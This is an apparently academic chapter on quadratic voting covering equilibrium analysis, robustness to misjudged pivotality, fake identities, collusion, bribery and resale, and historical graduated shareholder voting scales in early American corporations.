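In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) keep the quadratic schedule, in which x votes cost x², and ask how voters will behave if they work out how likely their own votes are to change the result. Each voter knows how much the outcome is worth to them and how these values are distributed in the population, but not any other voter's value. In equilibrium, each voter buys the number of votes that is best for them given how the others buy. To make the proofs manageable, Lalley and Weyl assume that the result shifts gradually when the vote is nearly tied, as it might if close results led to recounts.

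Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss from choosing the wrong side, as a share of what is at stake, falls towards zero as the electorate grows. In a large electorate, pivotality is nearly the same for all but a few voters, whereas the simple argument for quadratic voting assumes it is exactly the same for everyone.

How people buy depends on whether the two sides are balanced in expected value. If they are, each person buys votes roughly in proportion to their value, and the number of votes per dollar of value shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of voters. Suppose everyone buys b votes per dollar of value. Voters' values vary by chance, so the spread of the vote total is proportional to b × √N, and the chance of a near-tie is proportional to 1/(b × √N). The buyer's rule makes b proportional to that chance, so b² is proportional to 1/√N, and b to N^(−1/4). In an electorate 16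 times as large, each person buys half as many votes for the same value.

Even then, purchases are not exactly proportional. Someone who buys many votes moves the expected result away from a tie, so each further vote is slightly less likely to change the outcome, and the keenest voters buy slightly fewer votes than they would if purchases were proportional. This can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, but the effect fades as purchases get smaller.

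### Why a few people may buy far more

When one side is the favourite, there can be an equilibrium in which most voters are "moderates", who buy tiny quantities of votes in proportion to how much they value the outcome. Very occasionally, the side with less at stake also has an "extremist", who buys enough votes to overturn the result alone.

Suppose the favourites' expected lead is five votes, and the most that any opponent could have at stake is $100. At x² dollars for x votes, that opponent could buy six votes for $36 and win. Many opponents with somewhat less at stake could do the same, so the favourites would no longer be favourites. The expected lead therefore has to be close to ten votes, which would cost an opponent the full $100.

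But the lead can't become so big that nobody would ever overturn it. If it did, votes would almost never matter, so the moderates would buy very few and the lead would shrink again. In equilibrium, only an opponent at the very top of the range finds it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the lead. The chance that a given voter is that extreme is of order 1/N², so the chance that the electorate contains such a person is of order 1/N. That small chance gives everyone else a reason to buy votes.

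For a rough estimate of the size of the risk, let V* be the highest value an opponent can have, T the favourites' lead in total value, and q the chance that an extremist exists.

- The extremist buys about √V* votes, at a total cost of V*. A little more of a vote then costs 2√V* per vote, so by the buyer's rule it must add 2√V*/V*, or 2/√V*, to the chance of winning.
- A moderate's vote matters only if there is an extremist, so its pivotality is q × 2/√V*. On this schedule a voter buys half of pivotality times V, which here is q × V/√V*.
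- Adding up the moderates' votes gives the favourites a lead of q × T/√V*. In equilibrium this equals √V*, so

q = V*/T.

The answer agrees with an approximation by Weyl, reported in Lalley and Weyl's 2015 draft. If the hundred-voter referendum had 10,000 voters, with supporters still ahead by an average of $2 per voter and V* at $100, T would be $20,000 and an extremist would defeat the proposal about 0.5 per cent of the time. With a million voters, the figure would be 0.005 per cent. A supporter with $20 at stake would buy a hundredth of a vote in the electorate of 10,000 and a ten-thousandth in the electorate of a million.

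The calculation assumes that values have an upper limit. If they have a long tail instead, as incomes do, extremists are more common. Weyl estimates that with a tail like that of US incomes, the loss shrinks only as 1/√N. The loss could be several per cent with many thousands of voters but would be negligible with millions.

Lalley and Weyl prove the 1/N rate for bounded values when one side is the favourite, and conjecture it for a balanced electorate. They also conjecture, but could not prove, that the results hold without the smoothing of close votes. Real people may not play the extremist's part, since it requires someone to recognise that their stake is among the highest in the electorate and to pay nearly all of it for a win. Kaplow and Kominers expect that actual purchases may depart sharply from the equilibrium for psychological and social reasons.

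### Small electorates

A theorem about very large electorates doesn't help a committee or a club. The figures for small groups come from Weyl's approximations and computer calculations, an early version of work he later circulated with Bharat Chandar. Lalley and Weyl summarise these figures, which measure expected loss on a scale from 0, for a rule that always picks the side with more at stake, to 100 per cent, for a rule that always picks the other side. A coin toss scores 50 per cent.

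One example is based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, adjusted so that the two sides have equal expected value. The loss is about 4.5 per cent with 101 voters and 0.0045 per cent with 100,001. It arises entirely because same-sex marriage loses too often, as one would expect if the voters who care most hold back from buying votes. When one side is the favourite, the loss is slightly more than double. More precise calculations for moderate populations suggest that these figures are two to three times too high.

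Below about 50 voters the approximations are useless, so Weyl computed equilibria directly for a variety of value distributions. The loss under quadratic voting was never above 4 per cent and was usually much lower, whereas majority rule often did badly. However, these are selected examples, and they assume that every member of a small group finds the equilibrium. Goeree and Zhang's participants in Zürich bought more votes than in equilibrium, and their losses under quadratic voting, measured on the same scale, were between 3.5 and 7.6 per cent.

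### Not knowing how opinion divides

The equilibrium also assumes that voters know how values are distributed. In most referendums they don't even know how many people support the proposal. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) studies this uncertainty without full proofs. The analysis rests on what Weyl calls a "conjecture", meaning that his confidence in it is closer to 75 per cent than to the 90 per cent or more he requires for a "claim".

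If support is uncertain, a voter's own opinion is slight evidence of how others will vote. Supporters of the underdog therefore think the race is a little closer than it looks, and expect a vote to matter more. As a result, they buy too many votes relative to supporters of the favourite.

The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the values are still $20 and $10, but voters know only that supporters make up 40 per cent of the electorate on average. In a large electorate, near-ties happen only if the true share of supporters is close to one particular figure, s. By Bayes' rule, supporters think that share s/0.4 times as likely as an outsider would, and opponents think it (1 − s)/0.6 times as likely. Both multiply their purchases accordingly, so the vote is tied when

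s × 20 × s/0.4 = (1 − s) × 10 × (1 − s)/0.6,

which gives s = 36.6 per cent. The two sides' total values are equal when s is 33.3 per cent, so the proposal wrongly fails if support lies between these figures. With 35 supporters in every hundred voters, for instance, supporters have $700 at stake and opponents $650. But if supporters buy 18.3 votes each instead of 20, and opponents 10.6 instead of 10, the proposal loses by about 687 votes to 641. With 40 supporters it still passes.

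Such mistakes do little harm, because they happen only when the two sides have nearly the same amount at stake. In Weyl's examples, quadratic voting never loses more than 5 per cent, while majority rule usually loses more than 10. In his version of the California referendum, quadratic voting loses 4 per cent and majority rule loses 47. Majority rule does better than quadratic voting in some cases, notably when values are spread symmetrically around their average. In a large electorate, majority rule then makes no mistakes, while quadratic voting loses up to 2.2 per cent.

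In these examples, voters start from the same beliefs and update them correctly. Real campaigns give their own followers information, and sometimes false hope, that the other side never receives. In the running example, correct updating makes the supporters' estimate of the chance that a vote is pivotal 13 per cent lower than the opponents'. A gap of more than 25 per cent would defeat the proposal, and the theory does not rule out one that large between groups who follow different news.

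### Voters who misjudge their influence

Weyl also considers voters who are simply wrong about pivotality. Each multiplies the true figure by a personal error factor, which averages 1, has standard deviation σ, and is unrelated to the voter's value or side. (Weyl's fuller version also lets people exaggerate small chances more than large ones.)

Most of these errors cancel out if one side has a clear lead in total value. In the hundred-voter referendum, where supporters buy twenty votes each and opponents ten, errors would reverse the result about 0.4 per cent of the time with a σ of 0.5 and about 9 per cent of the time with a σ of 1. The risk would soon become negligible in a larger electorate with the same proportions.

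The errors don't cancel in a balanced electorate, because the difference between the two sides' total values is then itself a matter of chance and grows no faster than the errors do. The expected loss approaches

½ × (1 − 1/√(1 + σ²))

however many people vote. This is 5.3 per cent if σ is 0.5 and 14.6 per cent if σ is 1. Majority rule loses about 10 per cent in a balanced electorate if values follow a bell curve, and about 24 per cent in the balanced version of the California example. Weyl writes that σ would have to be 57 and 270 per cent for quadratic voting to do as badly. By his own formula those are the figures for σ², and σ itself would have to be about 76 and 164 per cent. The correction makes quadratic voting look more robust in the first case and less so in the second.

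Some people may buy votes to express themselves, whether or not the votes affect the result. If their satisfaction per vote is proportional to how much they care, with the same kind of random variation between people, the formula for the loss in a balanced electorate is unchanged. If their satisfaction depends only on their share of all the votes cast, the motive weakens as the electorate grows, and the loss is at most about σ²/(4√N). With a σ of 1 and 10,000 voters, that limit is about 0.25%.

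When one side is the favourite, exaggerated or expressive voting can even help. Moderates buy more votes than in the standard equilibrium, so the lead grows and an extremist has to pay more to overturn it. With expressive voters and a tail like that of US incomes, Weyl's reasoning implies that the loss shrinks as 1/N² instead of 1/√N.

All this depends on the errors being unrelated to value and reasonably widespread. If most people thought a vote was worthless and a few overrated it enormously, quadratic voting would in effect count only those few, and Weyl accepts that majority rule could then do better. The Zürich participants' errors were related to value, since those with more at stake bought fewer votes for each point of value, and adding more voters would not average that out.

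## Fake identities, collusion and resale

A rising schedule charges more for a person's twentieth vote than for the first, so the organiser has to know which purchases belong to the same person. A buyer who can pass as several people can buy the cheap early votes several times. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Suppose x votes cost x² dollars and one buyer controls k identities. (In this section, k counts identities and is no longer a sum of money.) The cheapest plan is to split the purchase evenly, so each identity buys x/k votes and the total bill is

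k × (x/k)² = x²/k.

Suppose the hundred-voter referendum uses the version of the quadratic schedule in which x votes cost 0.05 × x² cents. An honest opponent buys ten votes for 5 cents, while an opponent with 22 identities buys ten under each name, or 220 votes for $1.10. The other 59 opponents buy 590 votes, so the proposal loses by 810 to 800. At a Δp of 0.001, the 220 votes are worth $2.20 to the fraudster, who gains $1.10 after paying for them, compared with 5 cents for an honest opponent.

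Splitting votes across fake identities saves more on steeper schedules. Using ten identities cuts the cost of a given number of votes to a tenth on a quadratic schedule and to a hundredth on a cubic one. Under the single-vote rule, each identity pays the fee c for one vote, so k votes cost k × c, which is a flat price. If voting is free, the extra votes are free too. Splitting saves nothing on a schedule that is already flat.

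A false identity can also do more damage in a quadratic vote than in a head count, where it cancels one honest vote. On the quadratic schedule, somebody with $100 at stake buys 100 votes under each name, as many as ten ordinary opponents buy together.

### Why only a flat price is immune

Nobody can save money by splitting a purchase if buying x + y votes under one name never costs more than buying x under one name and y under another:

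C(x + y) ≤ C(x) + C(y).

Schedules with bulk discounts pass this test, but they let two people save by putting their purchases under one name. To prevent that, the organiser also needs

C(x + y) ≥ C(x) + C(y).

Both conditions hold only if the two sides are equal, so total cost must be additive. Two votes then cost 2 × C(1), three cost 3 × C(1), and so on. Two half-votes together cost C(1), so each costs half of that, and the same reasoning covers every other fraction. If more votes never cost less, any quantity between fractions must follow the same rule, because its cost lies between the costs of the fractions on either side. Therefore C(x) = C(1) × x, which is a flat price.

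An organiser who doesn't mind people merging their purchases could drop the condition that merging saves no money, but this would only add schedules with discounts for large buyers, which is the opposite of what most designers want.

### The price of a false identity

False identities usually cost something, if only the trouble of registering. Let each one cost s. A buyer who gets y votes from each identity pays C(y) + s for every y votes, or

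(C(y) + s)/y

per vote. The buyer chooses the y that makes this average as low as possible and then repeats the same small purchase under as many names as necessary. For large purchases, the schedule has collapsed to a flat price equal to its lowest average cost per vote, identity included. Under the single-vote rule that price is c + s.

If y votes cost y² dollars, the average is y + s/y, which can also be written as

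2√s + (y − √s)²/y.

The second term is never negative, and it is zero when y = √s. The flat price is therefore 2√s per vote, half for the vote and half for the identity. With the schedule from the running example, the same steps give 2√(0.05 × s) cents, with s in cents. The table shows the cheapest way to buy 1,000 votes, for which an honest buyer would pay $500.

| Price of an identity | Votes per identity | Identities needed | Price per vote | Total for 1,000 votes |
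|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cents | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 cents | $1 |
| 1.25 cents | 5 | 200 | 0.5 cents | $5 |
| 5 cents | 10 | 100 | 1 cent | $10 |
| 20 cents | 20 | 50 | 2 cents | $20 |
| $5 | 100 | 10 | 10 cents | $100 |

Making identities four times as expensive only doubles the price of a vote. Fraud is profitable when that price is below Δp × V, the value of a vote to the buyer. If an identity costs 5 cents, a vote costs 1 cent, which is exactly what it is worth to an opponent. Opponents therefore want as many identities as they can get when each costs less than 5 cents, and supporters do when each costs less than 20 cents. Somebody with $100 at stake would pay up to $5 per identity. Doubling a voter's stake quadruples the most they would pay for an identity, so checks that stop ordinary voters may not stop those with the most at stake.

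*Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) proves a similar result for markets in which large buyers pay more per unit. If every false identity costs the same, a rational buyer creates either none or an unlimited number. In practice, buyers would stop when they ran out of money or when more votes hardly changed the odds of winning. The paper also notes that a second false identity may be easier to create than the first, which would make large frauds cheaper than a constant cost s per identity implies.

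Organisers could raise s by making registration expensive for everybody. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that any cost most people can afford is a small expense for a wealthy attacker, while a higher one shuts out honest people with little money. It also predicts that many ordinary participants would each create a few false identities, which could be harder to notice than one enormous fraud.

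### Token votes and matching funds

Blockchains are a hard case because anyone can open any number of accounts without giving a name. Many blockchain projects are run as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens they own, usually one vote per token. Some designers would instead give √w votes to an account with w tokens, so that x votes require x² tokens.

*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that splitting defeats this and every similar rule. If an account of some size gets any votes, an attacker can open many accounts of that size, so the attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to their money. Transaction fees correspond to s. For the square-root rule, the best attack costs 2√s tokens per vote, as in the derivation above. The attacker still owns half of those tokens after the vote.

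Bennett and colleagues calculated the dollar amount an attacker would have needed under different voting rules to match all the votes cast on a proposal. They used the ten most recent completed proposals at each of five DAOs, as of April 2026. The last column shows a fourth-root rule, which is equivalent to a cost elasticity of 4.

| DAO | One vote per token | Square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
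| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

An attacker who put the $74,900 for Uniswap into a single account would get only 1/259 of the votes required. These costs come from a model, not from observed frauds, and the model assumes that honest voters keep their tokens in their existing accounts and don't turn out in greater numbers to resist. Honest voters would probably respond to a visible attack, but they would need to make it more than a thousand times as expensive to restore the protection of one vote per token.

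People can also profit directly from false identities in quadratic funding, which uses the square-root rule to divide a sponsor's money among projects. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small gifts attract more money than one large gift of the same total. Gitcoin, which supports open-source software, used a version of this formula to distribute $25,000 in February 2019.

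*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) considers a sponsor who pays a tenth of the full quadratic amount. By the paper's arithmetic, a fraudster who gives $1 to their own project under each of 20 names gets back $40 for $20. This omits the nine-tenths of the original contributions that the paper's formula also passes on, so the project would receive $58. The paper concludes that a fraud needs more than ten identities to make a profit, but under the full formula two are enough, since they turn $2 into $2.20.

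### Checking who is who

Doubling the transaction fee on a blockchain raises the attacker's price per vote by only about 41 per cent. A fee that rose with each extra account could be more effective, but the organiser would have to know which accounts had the same owner. Refundable deposits only tie up an attacker's money temporarily, and an attacker can meet a minimum account age of several months by waiting.

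"Proof of personhood" systems try to give each person one credential. Worldcoin uses biometric scans, BrightID uses people's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport combines several kinds of evidence. Bennett and colleagues point out that such systems intrude on privacy, exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and leave room for a trade in credentials. If real people sell theirs, s is the market price of a credential, and a vote on the quadratic schedule still has a flat price. *New Online Communities* (2023) instead applies machine learning to networks of anonymous votes to find accounts that may belong to the same person.

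Bennett and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, though they do not test the combinations. One combination would require a proposal to win both a square-root vote and a vote with one vote per token. An attacker with thousands of accounts would still need millions of dollars' worth of tokens to pass anything at Uniswap, but large token holders would regain the veto that the square-root rule was meant to weaken. Another would require a majority of the weighted votes and support from a minimum number of verified people.

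A designer can also set a minimum price per vote. Buterin and colleagues suggest a formula that is close to a flat rate for tiny contributions and becomes quadratic only for larger ones. In a priced referendum, adding a charge of 0.2 cents to every vote would keep the price of a vote at or above that amount even if identities were free. As with any flat charge, though, only the keenest voters in a large electorate might still buy votes.

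### Buying for the group

Perfect identity checks wouldn't prevent real people from colluding. An opponent's vote helps all sixty opponents, but an opponent acting alone counts only their own $10. Suppose m opponents agree to count the benefit to all m of them when buying votes. Each member then values a vote at m × Δp × V, so on a quadratic schedule each buys m times as many votes as they would alone.

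Six colluding opponents can change the result. Each buys 60 votes for $1.80 instead of ten for 5 cents. Together with the other 54 opponents, they have 900 votes against the supporters' 800. On other schedules, a group of m people multiplies its votes by m^ρ, which for six people is about 2.4 if κ is 3 and 36 if κ is 1.5. A steep schedule therefore limits collusion better, although it rewards false identities more.

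Even if both sides are perfectly organised, the distortions don't cancel out, because each side's votes are then proportional to its total value multiplied by its number of members. The opponents have $600 times 60 members, or 36,000, and the supporters have $800 times 40 members, or 32,000, so the proposal fails.

Under the single-vote rule, a group cannot cast more than one vote per member, so collusion in a free vote gains nothing if everybody already votes. But with a fee of 1.5 cents, two opponents who act together value each vote at 2 cents, so both pay. If all sixty opponents did the same, the proposal would lose 60 to 40, as it does in a free vote.

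At a flat price of 1.5 cents, the pair would also start buying, but they would have no reason to stop at one vote each. If every opponent has $3 and every supporter 50 cents, seven colluding opponents can buy 1,400 votes and beat the forty supporters, who can afford 1,320. When budgets are large and the chance that a vote is decisive falls as people buy more, a coalition competes like one person with its members' combined value. Two colluding supporters with $20 each could outbid the one with $30 who would otherwise buy all the votes in favour.

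### How large a coalition has to be

Weyl estimates how much collusion a quadratic vote could withstand in an electorate the size of California's. The worst case is a secret pact among the people with the most at stake on one side, who know each other's values. If values have a long tail like US incomes, between three and seven colluders could do serious harm. Two colluders can be enough to make the pivotal and expected-externality mechanisms fail, so Weyl accepts that quadratic voting is hardly an improvement in this case.

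Two colluding voters can also be enough to change the result of a quadratic vote if there is a limit to how much any voter has at stake and one side is the favourite. If x votes cost x² dollars, overturning a ten-vote lead costs one person $100, but two people can do it by paying $25 each for five votes. Voters with a little more than $25 at stake are much easier to find than voters with more than $100 at stake.

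Members of a coalition may be tempted to cheat. If one of the six opponents secretly buys 10 votes instead of 60, that person saves $1.75 and lowers the chance of defeating the proposal by five percentage points, which costs them only 50 cents. Buterin and colleagues find the same weakness in a group that exploits quadratic funding. If a hundred people give $1,000 each and share the proceeds, a member who gives nothing gains about $800.

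Cheating is less tempting in a pact to overturn a lead. Once one partner has bought five of the ten votes, the other has a good reason to buy the remaining five for $25. Weyl estimates that, with long-tailed values, a pact in California would need nearly 100 members to do serious harm without giving any of them a reason to cheat, and argues that the authorities could probably detect a group that large. This protection disappears if values have an upper limit.

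Members of the public who suspect a conspiracy expect a closer result, so they buy more votes, and the conspirators have to spend more. If everybody knew that the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage were colluding, the expected loss in Weyl's California example would be about 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.058 per cent without collusion. Serious damage would take roughly a thousand colluders. By similar reasoning, a single fraudster would need one or two dozen identities if nobody suspected fraud, and hundreds of thousands if everyone did.

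The reassuring numbers depend on the public suspecting a conspiracy, but conspirators would try to avoid suspicion, so the small numbers may be the relevant ones. Large groups may not need to hide, however. A party, church or union could openly urge its members to buy votes for the common cause, and loyal members might comply even though cheating would save them money. Like the rest of Weyl's analysis of robustness, these results are not fully proved.

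Weyl concedes that a small group of extremists may achieve less under majority rule. However, the group's members also have less reason to cheat on one another under that system, and outsiders can't respond by buying more votes.

### Bribery and resale

A coalition is more dangerous if it can pay people to join. Eguia and Xefteris note that members who can make binding commitments and trade favours will buy votes until the price of one more equals its value to all of them together. An outsider with no vote can also pay people to join, because each voter's first few votes are cheap.

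Suppose the outsider wants the proposal in the running example to fail and asks different people to change their purchases by ten votes. All amounts are in cents.

| Voter | Requested change | Change in the voter's bill | Change in the value of the votes to the voter | Bribe needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Buy 20 against, not 10 | +15 | +10 | 5 |
| Indifferent person | Buy 10 against, not 0 | +5 | 0 | 5 |
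| Supporter | Buy 10 in favour, not 20 | −15 | −20 | 5 |

The bribe is the same in every row. Voters have already chosen the purchase that suits them best, so changing it by y votes in either direction leaves each of them worse off by 0.05 × y² cents. The outsider needs slightly more than two votes from each of the hundred voters to overcome the supporters' 200-vote lead. That costs about 0.2 cents per person, or 20 cents in total, whereas one person buying 200 votes would pay $20.

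Ordinary ballots are no safer in this example. In a free vote, an outsider who wanted the proposal to pass could pay 21 opponents a cent each to stay home. Under both rules, voters sell cheaply because they consider only the small effect of their own vote, as in Dekel and colleagues' model of competing vote buyers.

The cost of finding and persuading each person has the same effect as the price of a false identity. If that cost is 5 cents, the outsider does best by changing ten votes per person, at 1 cent a vote. An organiser has to know how many votes each person buys in order to bill them, but can conceal which side those votes support. This secrecy raises the outsider's cost further, because a bribed voter can't prove that they kept the bargain. Public voting records on a blockchain would let them prove it.

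*DAO Decentralization* (2023) warns that switching from one vote per token to a quadratic rule can make bribery cheaper. The switch gives small holders a larger share of the votes, so a briber who can still buy their support at the old price gets more voting power for the same money. If small holders raise their prices to match their new influence, this advantage disappears.

Resale would turn a quadratic schedule into a flat one even without false identities. Suppose the hundred voters may transfer votes after buying them, and all have enough money. Supporters will pay up to 2 cents a vote, so competition among them raises the resale price to 2 cents. At that price each opponent buys 20 votes from the organiser for 20 cents and resells them for 40, making a profit of 20 cents. That is more than the 5-cent gain from buying ten votes and using them. All 2,000 votes end up in favour of the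 proposal, and the same would happen with a thousand opponents. This is why Posner and Weyl would ban private deals, although a ban is hard to enforce where people can transfer votes anonymously or rent them out, as some token holders do.

### Rules that no coalition can exploit

Weyl asks how much harm coalitions would do. A stricter standard would require that no coalition can ever gain by misreporting what its members want. Bierbrauer and Hellwig proved in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (2016) that, under their assumptions, only rules that count the people for and against can meet this standard.

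In one example of collusion, ten people must each pay $4 if a project goes ahead. Seven value it at $3 and three at $10. The total value is $51 and the cost is $40, so the pivotal mechanism approves the project, and the seven lose $1 each. None of them can stop it alone by reporting a value of zero, because the total would still be $48. If all seven report zero, the total falls to $30, the project fails and nobody pays.

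Bierbrauer and Hellwig require a rule to treat people alike regardless of who they are. Whatever people believe about the others, each person must do best by reporting truthfully, and no group may gain by lying together. A group's plan to lie counts as a threat only if no smaller group within it would want to break away, and members can't pay each other.

These requirements first rule out payments that depend on a person's own report. Suppose the project fails. Anyone can then lower their report to zero without changing the decision or their own payment. If this lowered someone else's payment, the two could profit from a pact, so the lower report must leave everyone's payment unchanged. Once each person's report has been lowered to zero in turn, equal treatment requires equal payments. Since no payment changed along the way, the payments must have been equal from the start. Similar reasoning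 applies when the project succeeds, with reports raised to the maximum.

When everyone pays the same, people divide into those who gain from the project and those who lose. If stronger reports from the gainers could win approval, they would all exaggerate together, and the losers would do the same in the other direction. The decision can therefore depend only on how many people are on each side. The threshold can differ from a simple majority, such as 34 votes in the hundred-voter referendum.

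The theorem's requirement about individuals, like Drexl and Kleiner's, already excludes a quadratic schedule, so the theorem does not show that collusion alone ruins quadratic voting. Bierbrauer and Hellwig also point out that an organiser who knew how people's beliefs varied with their values could often design a coalition-proof rule that always made the best decision. They reject such rules because no real organiser would have that information. In a companion paper on large populations, they reach a similar conclusion while guarding only against pacts that benefit their members whatever those members believe.

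The theorem assumes that members of a coalition cannot pay each other, which helps voting pass its test. If they could, the rules that the theorem excludes would still fail, but voting would probably fail too, because people with a lot at stake could pay others to switch sides. Bierbrauer and Hellwig conjecture that such payments matter less in large groups, where each member would rather let someone else pay.

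## Vote schedules for shareholders and token holders

Shareholders have bought votes for centuries, because votes come with shares. A company's charter sets how many votes a block of shares carries, and therefore the price of each additional vote. But shares also pay dividends, and their owner can sell them after the vote. The prices below are the amounts an investor had to tie up, and the real cost of voting was usually much smaller.

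Early charters used three kinds of rule. One vote per shareholder is the single-vote rule, with the price of a share as the fee. One vote per share is a flat price. Graduated scales fell between these two, with each further vote requiring more shares than the earlier ones, often up to a maximum number of votes. In 1790, while designing the first Bank of the United States, Alexander Hamilton recommended a graduated scale as a "prudent mean" between the other two rules. He feared that one vote per share would let a few large holders combine to run the bank for their own benefit, but thought that one vote per shareholder would give large investors too little weight.

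### Two graduated scales

The English East India Company changed its voting rule several times. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes, its 1698 charter required £500 of stock for one vote and capped each member at five. For much of the eighteenth century, anyone with £500 of stock had a vote, even if they had held it for only an hour. Parliament's Regulating Act of 1773 then raised the requirement for one vote to £1,000 of stock and gave larger holders up to four votes.

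The U.S. Congress put a longer voting scale in the 1791 charter of the Bank of the United States, whose shares cost $400 each. A holder of one or two shares had one vote. Above two shares, each additional vote required two more shares, and that requirement rose to four, six, eight and finally ten as the holding grew. No shareholder could cast more than 30 votes.

| East India Company, 1773 | Bank of the United States, 1791 |
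|---|---|
| 1 vote for £1,000 | 5 votes for 10 shares |
| 2 votes for £3,000 | 10 votes for 30 shares |
| 3 votes for £6,000 | 15 votes for 60 shares |
| 4 votes for £10,000 (maximum) | 20 votes for 100 shares |
| – | 30 votes for 200 shares (maximum) |

The first four rows rise in the same proportions, 1 to 3 to 6 to 10. In the East India Company, the four votes cost £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £4,000, which is a price rising in equal steps. The Bank's price also rose in equal steps, but only after every five votes. It was $800 a vote up to ten shares, then $1,600, $2,400, $3,200 and $4,000. (The second vote was an exception. It took four shares in total, three more than the first.)

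On both scales, quadrupling the votes from the first row to the fourth multiplied the cost by ten, whereas an exact square would have multiplied it by sixteen. The cost elasticity over that range is ln 10/ln 4, or about 1.66. It is below 2 because these prices start at a full step instead of half a step, which matters when voters buy only a few steps' worth. From 5 votes to 30, the Bank's elasticity is about 1.67. Voters could not buy more than the maximum at any price, as under the single-vote rule. The charter let one person subscribe for at most 1,000 shares, which cost $400,000 and carried the same 30 votes as 200 shares.

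### Splitting shares among friends

Under a graduated scale, investors can gain votes by spreading a holding over several names. An investor with 200 shares in the Bank had 30 votes. Split equally among twenty friends, the same shares carried 100 votes, and split among 200 names they carried 200. In the East India Company, £10,000 of stock carried four votes in one name and ten votes in ten names. An investor with enough willing friends could therefore get votes at a flat price again, $400 each in the Bank or £1,000 each in the Company.

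Legislators responded with holding periods. Parliament required East India stockholders to have held their stock for six months before voting, and in 1773 lengthened this to a year. The Bank's charter required three months for any vote after the first election. The friend then had to own the shares legally for months, and in that time collected the dividends and could sell the shares or lose them to creditors. A holding period therefore raises the cost of each extra name without making it prohibitive. One critic of the East India Company complained that the directors risked their own fortunes by bringing in temporary stockholders six months before every election, and that these stockholders returned the stock after voting.

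Proxy voting made it easier to split shares among friends, because the friends did not have to attend or remember how to vote. The second Bank of the United States also limited each holder to thirty votes. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* describes an 1818 allegation that the bank's southern stockholders had obtained one vote per share by transferring shares to friends and collecting their proxies. In 1819 Congress imposed special requirements on anyone who tried to cast more than thirty votes. Virginia's 1837 banking law provided for an oath that a voter's shares were their own. In the 1870s some large shareholders of the Atlantic & North Carolina Railroad were still giving away stock and taking back proxies for it, until a judge stopped them in 1877.

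These cases do not show how common splitting was. *When Did Ownership Separate from Control?* (Hilt 2007) used the shareholder lists that New York companies had to submit for a tax in the 1820s. Hilt later checked whether companies with graduated scales had more shareholders with the same surname, as they would if investors had put shares in their relatives' names. The association was extremely small. Manufacturing companies, where splitting gained nothing because every share carried a vote, had more shared surnames than other companies. The test can't detect shares held by friends or in-laws, but it gives no sign that families widely evaded the scales.

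### How common each rule was

Hilt also read the charters of all 812 businesses that New York incorporated between 1790 and 1825. To compare scales, Hilt calculated an index by dividing votes by shares for every possible size of holding, from one share to the whole company, and averaging the results:

index = (1/N) × [v(1)/1 + v(2)/2 + … + v(N)/N],

where N is the number of shares in the company and v(n) is the number of votes that n shares carry. The index is 1 for one vote per share and falls as a scale becomes harder on large holders.

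| | Charters | One vote per share | Graduated scale | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnpikes | 304 | 1% | 98% | 0.23 |
| Manufacturing | 221 | 91% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Bridges | 86 | 55% | 41% | 0.70 |
| Insurance and finance | 74 | 93% | 3% | 0.96 |
| Banks | 43 | 63% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Others | 84 | 53% | 23% | 0.76 |
| All | 812 | 48% | 45% | 0.63 |

Only 2 per cent of the charters gave each shareholder one vote, and the rest did not specify a rule. The near-tie in the bottom row between one vote per share and graduated scales is largely due to two statutes. An 1807 act set a standard scale for turnpike companies, which had about four-fifths of the graduated scales. It gave one vote per share up to ten shares and one vote for every five shares after that. An 1811 act required one vote per share in most manufacturing companies. In the other four groups, about two-thirds of the charters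 gave one vote per share and just under a quarter used a graduated scale.

The historian Colleen Dunlavy studied about 1,200 charters that state legislatures granted between 1825 and 1835 and found a more democratic pattern. In that sample, 27 per cent of charters used graduated scales, and 65 per cent either restricted large holders in some way or gave each person one vote. Only seven expressly gave each person one vote, so the 65 per cent figure seems to depend on how one counts charters that did not state a voting rule. Dunlavy applies the old common-law rule of one vote per member to those charters. Hilt has questioned the result, and other scholars doubt that the common law had any clear rule for companies with shares.

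Voting restrictions on large holders persisted as business grew. In *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights*, Hansmann and Pargendler (2014) found such restrictions in 42.6 per cent of the 1850s charters that specified a voting rule, a higher share than in the 1820s. However, more than half of the charters in their collection specified no voting rule, and they excluded companies formed under general laws, which were common by the 1850s.

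### Why legislators restricted large holders

Dunlavy's explanation is that Americans after the Revolution thought of a company as a small republic and of its shareholders as citizens. This explanation fits the custom of deciding everything except the election of directors by a show of hands, with one vote per shareholder, but it doesn't explain why New York's legislators wanted equality among the owners of a turnpike and not of a mill. Wright, in *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics*, also objects to the word "democracies", because early companies relied on many checks against self-dealing besides votes.

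Hilt (2013), in *Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations*, interprets the scales as protection for small investors. Directors in the 1820s faced few legal limits on dealing with their own company, and on average they controlled about 40 per cent of the votes. An insider with 40 per cent of the shares who diverts a dollar from the company bears only 40 cents of the loss. Hilt found the most restrictive scales in the industries where ownership was most concentrated. Among publicly traded companies, those with more restrictive scales than others in their industry tended to have a higher market value. Both findings are correlations from one state, but they are what one would expect if investors paid more for shares in a company that a large holder could not easily loot.

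Hansmann and Pargendler reject this account and argue that the scales protected customers. Many shareholders of a turnpike or bridge used it themselves and would have wanted to stop a dominant owner from raising the tolls. But Hilt points out that many charters already limited prices. Virginia also fits the argument poorly, because its 1837 scale for manufacturing companies limited large holders' votes more than its 1817 scale for turnpikes did, even though a factory had fewer customers among its shareholders.

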